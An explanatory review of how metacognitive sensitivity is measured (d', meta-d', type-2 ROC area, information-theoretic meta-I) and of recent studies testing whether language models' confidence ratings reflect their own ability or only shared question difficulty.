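Suppose a judge reads sentences and labels each one positive or negative in tone. According to the theory, every sentence produces some internal evidence, $x$, that it is positive. Positive sentences produce more on average, but the two groups overlap. The standard version assumes that $x$ is normally distributed within each group, with the same spread in both. The judge says "positive" whenever $x$ exceeds a cutoff called the criterion, $c$.

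The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the judge calls positive. The false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that the judge calls positive. Sensitivity on the first-order task is

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. The result, pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations.

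If half of the sentences are positive, a judge with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% is right 84% of the time and has a $d'$ of about 2. Another judge, who calls a sentence positive at the slightest hint, has a hit rate of 97.7% and a false-alarm rate of 50%. Her $d'$ is also about 2, so she can tell the sentences apart just as well, but she is right only 74% of the time because her criterion is lower.

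### Scoring the ratings

Confidence ratings call for a similar table, with right and wrong answers in place of positive and negative sentences. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong answers | 5 | 15 |

The type-2 hit rate, $H_2$, is the share of right answers given with high confidence, which is 60 out of 80, or 0.75. The type-2 false-alarm rate, $F_2$, is the share of wrong answers given with high confidence, which is 5 out of 20, or 0.25. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the two rates would be about equal.

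A scale with more levels gives more pairs of rates. On a five-point scale, an experimenter can count only a 5 as high confidence, or 4 and above, and so on, for four pairs in all. Plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates and joining the points gives the type-2 ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar). The area under it is 0.5 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if it separates right from wrong perfectly. With only one threshold, as in the table, the area is

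$$\frac{1 + H_2 - F_2}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.75 - 0.25}{2} = 0.75$$

This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, if ties count as half.

Fleming and Lau advise against putting these two rates into the formula for $d'$ as well, which would give 1.35. If the evidence about the sentences follows two normal curves of equal spread, the evidence about right and wrong answers can't, because the criterion divides each of those curves into right and wrong answers. A $d'$ calculated this way changes merely because a person gives high ratings more often.

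### Why the score has to take task performance into account

The area under the type-2 curve has a different weakness. It depends on how well the person does the first-order task. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone who guesses on every item of a two-choice test. She gets half of them right by luck and cannot tell her lucky guesses from her unlucky ones. More generally, easier questions tend to raise the area even if the person is no better at judging her own answers.

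Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, proposed a measure called meta-$d'$ to deal with this. They assume an ideal judge who bases her confidence on the same evidence $x$ that she used to answer, and who reports high confidence when $x$ lies far from the criterion on either side. For a judge with a neutral criterion and confidence cutoffs at a distance $k$ from it, the type-2 rates are

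$$H_2 = \frac{\Phi(d'/2 - k)}{\Phi(d'/2)}, \qquad F_2 = \frac{\Phi(-d'/2 - k)}{\Phi(-d'/2)}$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given point. If $d'$ is 2 and $k$ is 1, the ideal judge is highly confident in 59% of her right answers and 14% of her wrong ones. Moving $k$ traces out her whole type-2 curve, so $d'$ and the criterion determine that curve completely.

Maniscalco and Lau then run the calculation backwards. They take a real person's confidence ratings and find the $d'$ that an ideal judge would have needed to produce them. This value, called meta-$d'$, has the same units as $d'$, so dividing it by $d'$ gives a measure of metacognitive efficiency, which is metacognitive sensitivity relative to task performance. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 as meaning that 30% of the evidence available for the decision was lost in forming the confidence rating.

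Maniscalco and Lau (2014) demonstrated this in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* with ten million simulated trials. They gave a simulated judge a $d'$ of 2 and added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the evidence before each confidence rating. The judge's meta-$d'$ was 1.07, so the ratio of meta-$d'$ to $d'$ was about 0.53.

They also point out that the ratio, meta-$d'/d'$, is not always the right measure. If two judges both have a meta-$d'$ of 1, their ratings separate right answers from wrong ones equally well, and that is all a user needs to know when deciding which answers to trust. But if the first judge has a $d'$ of 1 and the second a $d'$ of 2, the first has made full use of her evidence in her ratings, while the second has used only half of hers.

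The ratio can also exceed 1. Suppose the 100 questions in the table had two possible answers each and the model favoured neither. Its $d'$ would be about 1.68. An ideal judge would need a $d'$ of about 2.22 to produce those confidence ratings, so the ratio would be about 1.3. A ratio above 1 can occur if the normal curves describe the evidence poorly, or if the judge learns something between answering and rating. For example, people who answer in a hurry often notice their mistake a moment later.

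### Confidence measured in bits

Dayan proposed a simpler measure, called meta-I, which makes no assumptions about normal curves. It is the amount by which a confidence rating reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right:

$$\text{meta-I} = H(\text{correct}) - H(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence})$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its entropy in bits is $-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. This is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty.

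In the table above, 80% of the answers are right, so the uncertainty about whether an answer is right is 0.72 bits before the confidence rating is known. Of the 65 answers with high confidence, 60 are right, which leaves 0.39 bits of uncertainty about each. Of the 35 with low confidence, 20 are right, which is close to a coin toss and leaves 0.99 bits. The weighted average is 0.60 bits, so knowing the confidence rating removes about 0.12 of the original 0.72 bits, or 17%.

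High percentages are hard to get, even for ratings that beat the ideal judge. Dayan works through the results of a person who judged which way a faint pattern was tilted. She got 855 of 998 trials right, including 415 of the 420 on which she was confident. Her ratings removed 0.094 of the 0.593 bits of uncertainty about whether she was right, or 16%. A judge with a $d'$ of 1 is right 69% of the time, which leaves 0.89 bits of uncertainty. Even an ideal rater with the same evidence could remove only 0.052 of those bits, or 6%.

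Dayan therefore suggests two ways to turn meta-I into a measure of efficiency. One divides it by the total uncertainty, as in the 17% above. The other divides it by the meta-I that an ideal rater with the same $d'$ would achieve, which again assumes normal curves but makes the result comparable to the meta-$d'$ ratio. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* (2025) tested measures of this kind on people matching faces.

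Unlike meta-$d'$, meta-I gives credit for a finer scale, so someone who can reliably distinguish an 82% chance of being right from an 88% chance scores higher than someone who calls both "fairly sure". Small samples inflate meta-I, so researchers shuffle the ratings at random, calculate how much information appears by chance and subtract it. Meta-I also ignores whether confidence rises or falls with accuracy. A model that was highly confident in its wrong answers and unsure of its right ones could score as well as a model with the opposite pattern. Its area under the type-2 curve would be below 0.5, however, so it is safer to report that area alongside meta-I.

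### Three models on two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean applied meta-$d'$ to three models from 2025, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. They chose three tasks with two possible answers, as the method requires. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether somebody had deleted a "the" from it. In the same reply, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each sentence went into a new conversation. The sentiment task used 20,000 sentences, and the other two used 10,000 each.

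| Task | Model | $d'$ | Meta-$d'$/$d'$ | Area under type-2 curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
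| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All the ratios were high but reliably below 1. In their ratings, the models used between 65% and 90% of the evidence that their answers implied they had.

The results also illustrate why the correction for task performance matters. GPT-5's ratings of its own answers had a much larger area for tone than for speech and writing, but its ratio was practically the same on both tasks, so the difference in area came from task difficulty. Across all nine combinations, the area rose and fell with $d'$ (a rank correlation of 0.9). The two measures can even rank two results in opposite orders. DeepSeek's ratings of tone had a larger area than Mistral's ratings of speech and writing, but a lower ratio.

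Some of the low areas have another cause. On the second and third tasks the models used only part of the scale, and Mistral hardly used more than two of the five points. Answers with the same rating count as ties, which pull the area towards 0.5.

The comparison between models also needs some caution because GPT-5 reasoned before replying, whereas DeepSeek ran in a mode without reasoning. Reasoning about a sentence first may help a model report how doubtful the case is, so the gap between the two could reflect the extra reasoning.

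In a second experiment, Servajean and Servajean told the models that one of the two answers would be risky if wrong. A sensible judge should then demand more evidence before giving that answer, which means moving the criterion. GPT-5 did so on every task. When it judged speech against writing, its criterion was −1.21 when one answer was risky and 1.00 when the other was. The other two models usually moved theirs in the right direction too, but by less.

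In 23 of 27 comparisons, $d'$ showed no clear change. It would have dropped if the models had avoided the risky answer by switching some of their answers at random. This suggests that they mostly switched their answers on the doubtful sentences, and so had some graded measure of doubt. GPT-5 was a partial exception, since its $d'$ on the missing-word task differed by up to 41% between the risk conditions.

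### Questions with more than two answers

Meta-$d'$ does not work for questions that lack two possible answers, and most questions people ask chatbots are of this kind. Cacioli found this out after publishing results that relied on the measure.

Calculating $d'$ requires two kinds of items, such as positive and negative sentences, and a response that sorts them. A question like "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" has neither. A researcher can instead treat right and wrong answers as the two kinds of items, and confidence as the response that sorts them. But then the hit rate for $d'$ is the share of right answers given with high confidence, which is also the type-2 hit rate. In the example with 100 questions, $d'$ and meta-$d'$ would both come from the same four numbers, so their ratio has to be close to 1, regardless of how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

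The first version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* made this mistake. Its ratios varied little, and the variation turned out to reflect the shapes of the confidence distributions. Cacioli later showed that the ratios ranked the models almost exactly as a measure of unequal spread did (a rank correlation of 0.95). Later versions of the paper use Dayan's meta-I divided by the total uncertainty.

The study tested four small open models on 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures, for 224,000 answers in all. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. This is not a self-report, since software can read it off without asking the model anything, and Cacioli describes it as a measure of fluency.

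A check of the marking overturned a pattern reported in version two of the paper, that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was. An automatic scorer had counted an answer as right only if it matched an accepted answer exactly or was spelled very similarly, so it tended to reject answers that put the correct name inside a longer sentence. Some models are wordier than others, and in a comparison with 1,200 human judgements, the scorer had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's.

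Cacioli changed the scorer to accept an answer that contained the right name, and recalculated everything. The figures below are for a temperature of 1, with those from version two in brackets.

| Model | Accuracy on TriviaQA | Uncertainty removed, TriviaQA | Uncertainty removed, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% (42.8%) | 30.0% (29.2%) | 14.5% (14.0%) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% (42.7%) | 20.6% (32.8%) | 8.5% (24.3%) |
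| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% (54.3%) | 26.3% (27.6%) | 15.7% (19.2%) |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% (60.0%) | 15.1% (14.3%) | 10.8% (10.8%) |

In the corrected results, Mistral's confidence dropped from the most informative on TriviaQA to the second least. The rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA, and was zero on Natural Questions. With only four models, a correlation at least as strong as 0.80, positive or negative, arises by chance one time in three, so little evidence remains that more accurate models have less informative confidence. The corrected paper's abstract still describes Gemma-2's confidence as the least informative on both datasets, but Mistral's was lower on Natural Questions.

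Marking errors can bias the results as well as add noise. If a model's long answers tend to have a different average log-probability from its short ones, and the scorer rejects the long ones, confidence will appear to predict mistakes when it really predicts length. This probably inflated Mistral's score. An earlier paper, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), reported that the scorer missed about 30% of right answers, but argued that this would not affect the ordering of the conditions. That could hold for one model at different temperatures, but the correction shows that it doesn't hold between models.

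With the new scorer, confidence was still least informative on science and technology questions for all four models. Discarding the half of the answers with the lowest confidence still raised accuracy more for the models with more informative confidence. Llama-3-Base's accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0%, and Gemma-2's only from 62.7% to 80.1%. The marking remains imperfect. Judging by another human check, 18.4% of the answers that the new scorer rejects are right.

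### How the scale affects the ratings

Researchers who ask models for a numerical confidence rating usually use a scale from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that models use very little of this scale. They gave six models questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. The three most frequent ratings made up 78% to 92% of each model's total. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of questions, and answered 79% of those correctly. GPT-5.2's most frequent rating was 95.

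When Dai and Wang asked for ratings between 0 and 73 instead, most were still multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B, the smallest of the six models, put 21% of its ratings well outside the permitted range. A person who understood the instructions would be unlikely to do this, and it suggests that the ratings partly reflect which numbers are common in the training text.

Dai and Wang also report that a scale from 0 to 20 gives better ratings than one from 0 to 100. The efficiency ratio rose for all six models, including from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 lowered the ratio for all six, to 0.69 for GPT-5.2.

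These ratios are hard to interpret. Dai and Wang calculate both $d'$ and meta-$d'$ from confidence, split by whether the answer was right, so Cacioli's objection seems to apply to them. The mathematics problems also have no fixed set of options. Their formula for meta-$d'$ is the simple difference of $z$ values that Fleming and Lau advise against. Maniscalco and Lau warned in 2014 that estimating $d'$ with confidence ratings may mix up the two kinds of sensitivity.

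Some of the differences between scales may also come from the cutoff for high confidence. Dai and Wang convert every scale to run from 0 to 1 and count ratings above 0.9 as high, with 0.95 as an alternative cutoff. With the 0.9 cutoff, a rating of 95 counts as high on a scale from 0 to 100, but on a scale from 60 to 100 it becomes 0.875 and counts as low. A model that gave 95 on both scales would therefore appear less confident on the second, even if it was only repeating the number by default. The cutoff also means that both 19 and 20 count as high on the 20-point scale, but only 10 does on the 10-point scale.

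The clustering of ratings does not depend on any of this. A model may have a finely graded internal signal of doubt and still output "95" nearly every time, so its ratings would underestimate what it could report. Experimenters should check how a model distributes its ratings before calculating anything from them.

### Problems with the ratio in human research

*Measuring metacognitive performance* (2021) found that even on two-choice tasks, the ratio of meta-$d'$ to $d'$ still depends on how well people do the task, which its inventors had hoped to avoid. The ratio depends on task performance less than the difference between meta-$d'$ and $d'$ does.

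Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures on six large sets of human data. Going from hard to easy items raised the area under the type-2 curve by 2.29 standard deviations and meta-$d'$ by 2.47, while the ratio meta-$d'$/$d'$ fell by 0.18. Dividing by $d'$ therefore removes most of the dependence on difficulty but slightly overcorrects. The ratio also rose by 0.27 standard deviations when Rahnev recoded the ratings to make people look more confident overall. A tendency to favour one of the two answers had little effect, though that test had only ten participants.

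The ratio was also unstable from day to day. With 400 trials per day, its reliability was only 0.42, where 1 means that people's scores stay the same relative to each other. No other measure was clearly better in every respect.

The instability may be less of a problem for language models, because an experimenter can run 10,000 trials in an afternoon. But a large sample does not remove bias. Models differ a lot in how often they report being certain, so small differences between their ratings may partly reflect this tendency. Differences as large as the one between GPT-5 and DeepSeek are harder to attribute to it.

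### The ideal observer is not an outside observer

What researchers often call the "ideal observer" behind meta-$d'$ is a formula, so the ratio doesn't compare the model with another judge. Maniscalco and Lau imagine a subject who behaves exactly as signal detection theory predicts, and meta-$d'$ is how good she would have to be at the task to produce the real subject's ratings. They call the result "descriptive but not explanatory" because very different processes could lead to the same value.

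Self-advantage, by contrast, requires a third party to rate the same answers. If a second model reads the 100 questions and answers from the earlier example and marks the same 65 as likely to be right, both models have an area of 0.75 and the self-advantage is zero. If the second model instead rates the answers at random, its area is about 0.5 and the self-advantage is about 0.25. The first model's ratio is 1.3 in both cases, because the ratio doesn't depend on the second model's ratings.

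Dayan's simulations split the person into an "actor", who answers, and a "rater", who judges the answer. The rater receives a noisy copy of the actor's evidence, along with some evidence of her own. In one simulation the actor had a $d'$ of 1 and the rater's own evidence was much better, and the ratio came out at 4.5. In the extreme case, the rater knows the correct answer but nothing about why the actor chose an answer, and her ratings are perfect, just as a teacher marking a test can find every mistake without any access to the pupil's mind.

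A low ratio does not rule out privileged self-access either. A model might have private information about its answers but report it badly, for instance by giving "95" as its confidence too often. If outside observers did even worse, the model would still have a self-advantage.

Servajean and Servajean do not claim that their models monitor themselves. GPT-5's ratio of 0.86 on the tone of sentences could mean that it detects its own uncertainty. It could equally mean that GPT-5 gives low confidence ratings to plainly ambiguous sentences, as any competent reader would. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an outside observer's ratings of the same answers.

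## Does a model's confidence reflect its own ability or only how hard the question is?

A confidence rating can separate right answers from wrong ones without containing any information about the model that gives it. Suppose a quiz has 50 questions about European capitals and 50 about the mayors of small towns. A model that gives 95% confidence to every answer about a capital and 20% to every answer about a mayor will probably score well on metacognitive sensitivity, because language models generally know capitals better than mayors. Another model that rates the first model's answers by the same rule will get the same score.

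In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether a proposed answer was true, and trained models to predict from a question alone whether they would get it right. Large models did fairly well. Researchers still use both methods, but a good score on either could reflect the model's estimate of its own ability or only of how hard the question is.

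### Models find the same questions hard

Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, measured how closely a model's uncertainty tracks other models' failures. They tested eight open models on 500 competition mathematics problems from each of two collections. For each model, they defined a problem's difficulty as the share of the other seven that got it wrong. They reworded each problem in seven ways and recorded how often the model's answer changed. This inconsistency had a rank correlation with difficulty of 0.56 on one collection and 0.53 on the other. Average uncertainty over individual tokens correlated much more weakly with difficulty, at 0.26 and 0.24.

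Even among the problems it had solved, a model wavered more on those that other models got wrong (the correlations were 0.55 and 0.42). This would happen if wavering reflected how hard a problem is for models in general. But a model that solves a hard problem once might fail on another attempt, so its wavering could also reflect its own chance of success.

Stated confidence can follow even cruder cues, such as how famous a subject is. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that models typically rated their confidence at 5 for facts about famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, confidence was unrelated to fame but slightly higher when the model had known the fact in an earlier test (a correlation of 0.13, or about 2% of the variance). The paper calls this weak but genuine introspective access. However, some obscure facts appear in more documents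 than others, and a second model may well know the same ones, so the correlation could reflect how hard the questions are rather than introspection.

### Does confidence track one's own success better than another model's?

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested whether stated confidence contains anything beyond the shared signal. They define individuated metacognition as a model's ability to judge, without attempting an item, whether it in particular can do that item, beyond what a shared signal explains. They tested 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The six benchmarks covered general knowledge (SQuAD, with its source passages removed), academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), legal contracts (LegalBench), mathematics (MathBench and Omni-MATH) and scientific programming (SciCode).

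Before attempting each question, each model said yes or no to whether it could answer correctly without extra help, such as the answer options or a worked solution. Moran and Whiting analyzed these responses with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that explain why many measurements rise and fall together. Ordinary correlations would be misleading here because if one model says yes to 90% of the questions and another to 30%, their answers correlate weakly even if both models rank the questions identically. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each model has a continuous, normally distributed level of confidence and says yes when this level passes the model's own threshold. The tetrachoric correlation estimates how strongly those hidden levels correlate.

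A single factor accounted for 55% of the variance in confidence on SQuAD and 48% on MMLU-Pro. Moran and Whiting interpret this factor as a shared scale of difficulty, on which models differ mainly in their thresholds. This interpretation fits LegalBench less well, because the first factor accounted for 36% of the variance and the second for 31%. The data from the mathematics and programming benchmarks did not meet the assumption of normality, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

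Newer models also differ in threshold. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models judged authors' ages, and their average confidence ranged from 62 to 88 out of 100. The correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o. A rating was better evidence of which model had produced it than of whether the answer was right. The task is unusual, though, and models may judge themselves better on more familiar questions.

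A shared scale does not rule out self-knowledge, since models might also succeed on the same questions. Moran and Whiting therefore compared models in pairs. For each question they subtracted one model's confidence from the other's, did the same with their success, and correlated the two differences. Their statistic was Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, but the logic is easier to see with covariances. If $c$ is confidence and $p$ is success, then

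$$\mathrm{Cov}(p_A - p_B,\; c_A - c_B) = \big[\mathrm{Cov}(p_A, c_A) - \mathrm{Cov}(p_B, c_A)\big] + \big[\mathrm{Cov}(p_B, c_B) - \mathrm{Cov}(p_A, c_B)\big]$$

The first bracket measures how much better model A's confidence tracks A's success than it tracks B's. The second measures how much better B's confidence tracks B's success than it tracks A's. Their sum is therefore a kind of combined self-advantage for the two models.

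The average τ was very small, at 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MathBench. These values were statistically above zero, but on every benchmark except MathBench they were well below the values expected if each model had kept its own calibration and the two had no shared estimate of question difficulty.

Even a small positive τ can arise without item-level self-knowledge. For example, given an easy, a medium and a hard question, a strong model might get the first two right and say yes to both, while a weak model gets only the easy one right and says yes only to that. Their differences in confidence would match their differences in success perfectly, even though each model used only the shared difficulty ranking and a rough idea of its overall ability. When Moran and Whiting compared only pairs of models with similar accuracy, τ fell to about zero everywhere except on MathBench.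 This left fewer pairs, so the comparison could have missed a tiny effect.

The MathBench result came from pairs in which one model had training in step-by-step reasoning and the other did not (median τ of 0.129). When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and then reported how it went. This is a sensible way to answer, but Moran and Whiting's definition excludes it. It also would not count as privileged self-access if an observer could read the model's reasoning.

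They also compared two predictors, a model's own confidence and the consensus of all the models. To measure a model's own confidence, they asked one or two models per benchmark the confidence question 20 times and took the share of yes answers. The consensus was the average of all the models' single answers. The scores are areas under the ROC curve.

| Benchmark | Model | Own confidence | Consensus | Difference |
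|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | −0.020 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | −0.128 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | +0.002 |
| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | −0.058 |
| MathBench | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | −0.112 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | −0.064 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | −0.067 |

Someone who wants to know whether Claude 3 Haiku can answer a question would do better to ask a panel of models than to ask Claude 3 Haiku itself. But the panel can predict better even if Claude 3 Haiku has some private information that the panel lacks, because averaging many opinions cancels out much of their noise. To test for such information, one would have to check whether adding the model's own confidence to the panel's consensus improves the prediction.

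The models' consensus about difficulty is also a limited guide to their performance. On SQuAD, the main factor in confidence correlated 0.59 with the main factor in performance, but only 0.23 on questions that divided the models. On Omni-MATH, the same restriction lowered the correlation from 0.43 to 0.08. Narrowing the range of questions lowers almost any correlation, but these drops are large. Models seem to agree on which questions look hard, and they often make the same mistakes about difficulty.

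### Training models to predict each other

Asking a model for a yes or no without training it first may underestimate what it can do. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) instead finetuned models to predict whether an answer would be correct. They collected answers to MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. They trained each model on roughly 10,000 examples of its own results or the other's, then tested it on about 3,500 new questions. The predictor saw either the question alone or the question with the answer from the model it was predicting.

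| Predictor | Target | Area, answer hidden | Area, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |

With the answer shown, Qwen judged whether Llama's answers were correct much more accurately than Llama did, giving Llama a self-advantage of −0.087. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of MMLU right and Llama gets 78.3%. Llama also has particular difficulty recognizing its own mistakes, because the false belief that led to a wrong answer will usually make that answer look right.

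Hiding the answer removes most of that effect. Xiao and colleagues point out that the two models then predict Llama's correctness about equally well, with 77.6% accuracy for Llama and 78.2% for Qwen. But Llama is right about 78% of the time, so always predicting "right" would do as well as either model. Accuracy can therefore hardly reveal an advantage here, and the areas are more informative.

Qwen's area was 0.031 higher than Llama's when the target was Qwen, but only 0.006 higher when the target was Llama. Each model therefore did about 0.01 better on itself than its general skill as a predictor would suggest. The same calculation gives slightly smaller positive values for two pairs of smaller models that Xiao and colleagues tested. An area measured on 3,500 such questions has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so these results are compatible with no self-advantage or a very small one,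 but they rule out a large one, at least for this method and test.

Models without any finetuning showed no consistent advantage at judging themselves either. Among five small models, Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every target, but it was less accurate about itself than about any other target.

Xiao and colleagues then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B, which they call a generalized correctness model, on the results of eight different models. It predicted Qwen3-8B's success with an area of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's own results. The first copy had seen about eight times as many examples, which may account for some of the gain. Still, records of other models' successes and failures were useful for predicting Qwen3-8B's.

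In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that a model's answer is right from how the model did on 50 similar tasks on which it had stated similar confidence. Using another model's record usually worked almost as well as using the model's own, but it failed when the two models made different mistakes. A model's own record thus contains information specific to that model, but this is not privileged self-access, since anyone with the record can read it.

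### Scoring only the disagreements

If models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, researchers can score only the questions on which they differ. *Masked by Consensus* did this with probes. Its main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. After each model read a question, a probe tried to predict from the model's hidden states at the last token whether the target model would answer correctly. The self-probe used the target's own hidden states, and the observer's probe used another model's. Both probes were trained on whether the target answered correctly.

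Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. Where only one model was right, the self-probe performed better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but it had no advantage on mathematics.

The self-probe's advantage was small. In a further analysis that added the larger Qwen-3-32B, the significant differences in area on factual questions, averaged over layers, ranged from 0.015 to 0.034. The paper's figure of about 5% means that the self-probe closed about 5% of the gap between the best observer's area and a perfect score. For Gemma on TriviaQA, a difference of 0.034 closed 6.8% of that gap, which implies an area of about 0.50 for the best observer and 0.53 for the self-probe. Neither predicted much on the disputed questions.

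The selection also puts the observer's probe at a disadvantage. Suppose that both models are right on 600 of 1,000 questions, both are wrong on 200, and each alone is right on 100, and that the observer's hidden states perfectly encode its own success and nothing else. Its probe learns to predict that the target succeeds when the observer does and fails when the observer fails, which is correct on 80% of all questions. But the experimenter keeps only the 200 questions on which the two models' results differ, and the prediction is wrong on all of them. A target with no self-knowledge could guess at random on those questions and still score about 50 percentage points higher than the observer's probe.

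Real hidden states also contain a lot of information about the question, so the handicap will be milder in practice, but it will still bias the result in the same direction. Part of the measured advantage may come from private information in the observer rather than in the target. The advantage would still be evidence that some models encode something specific to themselves, but not that every target with a positive score does.

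*Masked by Consensus* trains the probes on all the questions, because a probe trained only on disagreements could simply learn to reverse the observer's signal. It also considers whether disagreements are just harder questions, and argues that difficulty should hurt both probes equally, whereas the observer's probe lost more. But the handicap would also cause that larger loss. The paper finds that the advantage appears only from about the tenth to fifteenth layer onwards, and attributes this to the target retrieving facts from its memory. The handicap would produce this pattern too, because the observer also retrieves facts in its later layers, and the better those layers encode its own success, the more they mislead its probe on disagreements.

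A fairer selection would rely on models outside the comparison, for example by keeping the questions that about half of them answer correctly. A fairer observer would have no successes of its own. The paper included one, an embedding model, which turns text into numbers but does not answer questions. Self-probes beat it by a small margin across all the factual questions, but not on mathematics. Their advantage on factual questions may exist only because the embedding model encodes fewer facts.

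Answer length, rather than anything about self-access, might explain the lack of an advantage in mathematics. The factual answers were at most 32 tokens long, so the hidden states the probe used, at the end of the question, may already contain most of what determines the answer. The mathematics answers were up to 2,048 tokens long, so those hidden states may not yet determine whether the model will make a mistake while working through the problem.

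### Why a probe's success need not reach the report

If a probe succeeds, the hidden states contain the information, but the layers that produce the model's words may not use it. *Masked by Consensus* never asked its models how confident they were, so its result concerns the information a self-report could use, not what the models would have reported.

Moran and Whiting found signs of such unused information in the text that models write before their verdict. They trained a simple classifier on features of the question and of this text, such as its length and the number of words like "maybe". The classifier predicted success better than the model's own yes or no on three of the six benchmarks. On LegalBench its area was 0.79, compared with 0.47 for the model. But unlike the model, the classifier had learned from examples of the model's successes and failures. It also reached 0.66 on LegalBench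 using only features of the question.

It is also hard to know what a probe measures. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested four models on questions that each had answered correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. Lu asked each model whether it believed its answers, then examined the right answers it rejected and the wrong answers it endorsed. Probes built from the difference between right and wrong answers mostly scored the endorsed wrong answers higher than the rejected right ones. The probes had tracked the model's judgement of its answer, which is usually correct. That judgement may be specific to the model and still not indicate its real ability. Lu took the readings at the end of the answer, so the result may not apply to readings taken at the end of the question.

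A model's stated confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer is presented as its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models on the same answers, presented either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own reply, depending on the method used to ask for confidence. An experiment that compares a model's ratings of its own answers with its ratings of another model's should therefore present both in the same way.

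### Acting on confidence instead of stating it

Psychologists can't ask animals for a confidence rating, so they let the animal skip trials and see whether it skips the ones it would have failed. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this idea for models released in 2024 and 2025. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on 50 questions. It then either answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the highest combined score. The questions were 447 graduate-level science problems and 500 obscure factual questions, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. An earlier, separate test established which ones the model could answer.

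A model could do well at this by passing on questions that merely look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled statistically for the topic, the type of answer, the length of the question, its share of non-alphabetic characters and, for the science problems, a human rating of difficulty. For models that return token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for the model's estimate of what percentage of college-educated people would know the answer.

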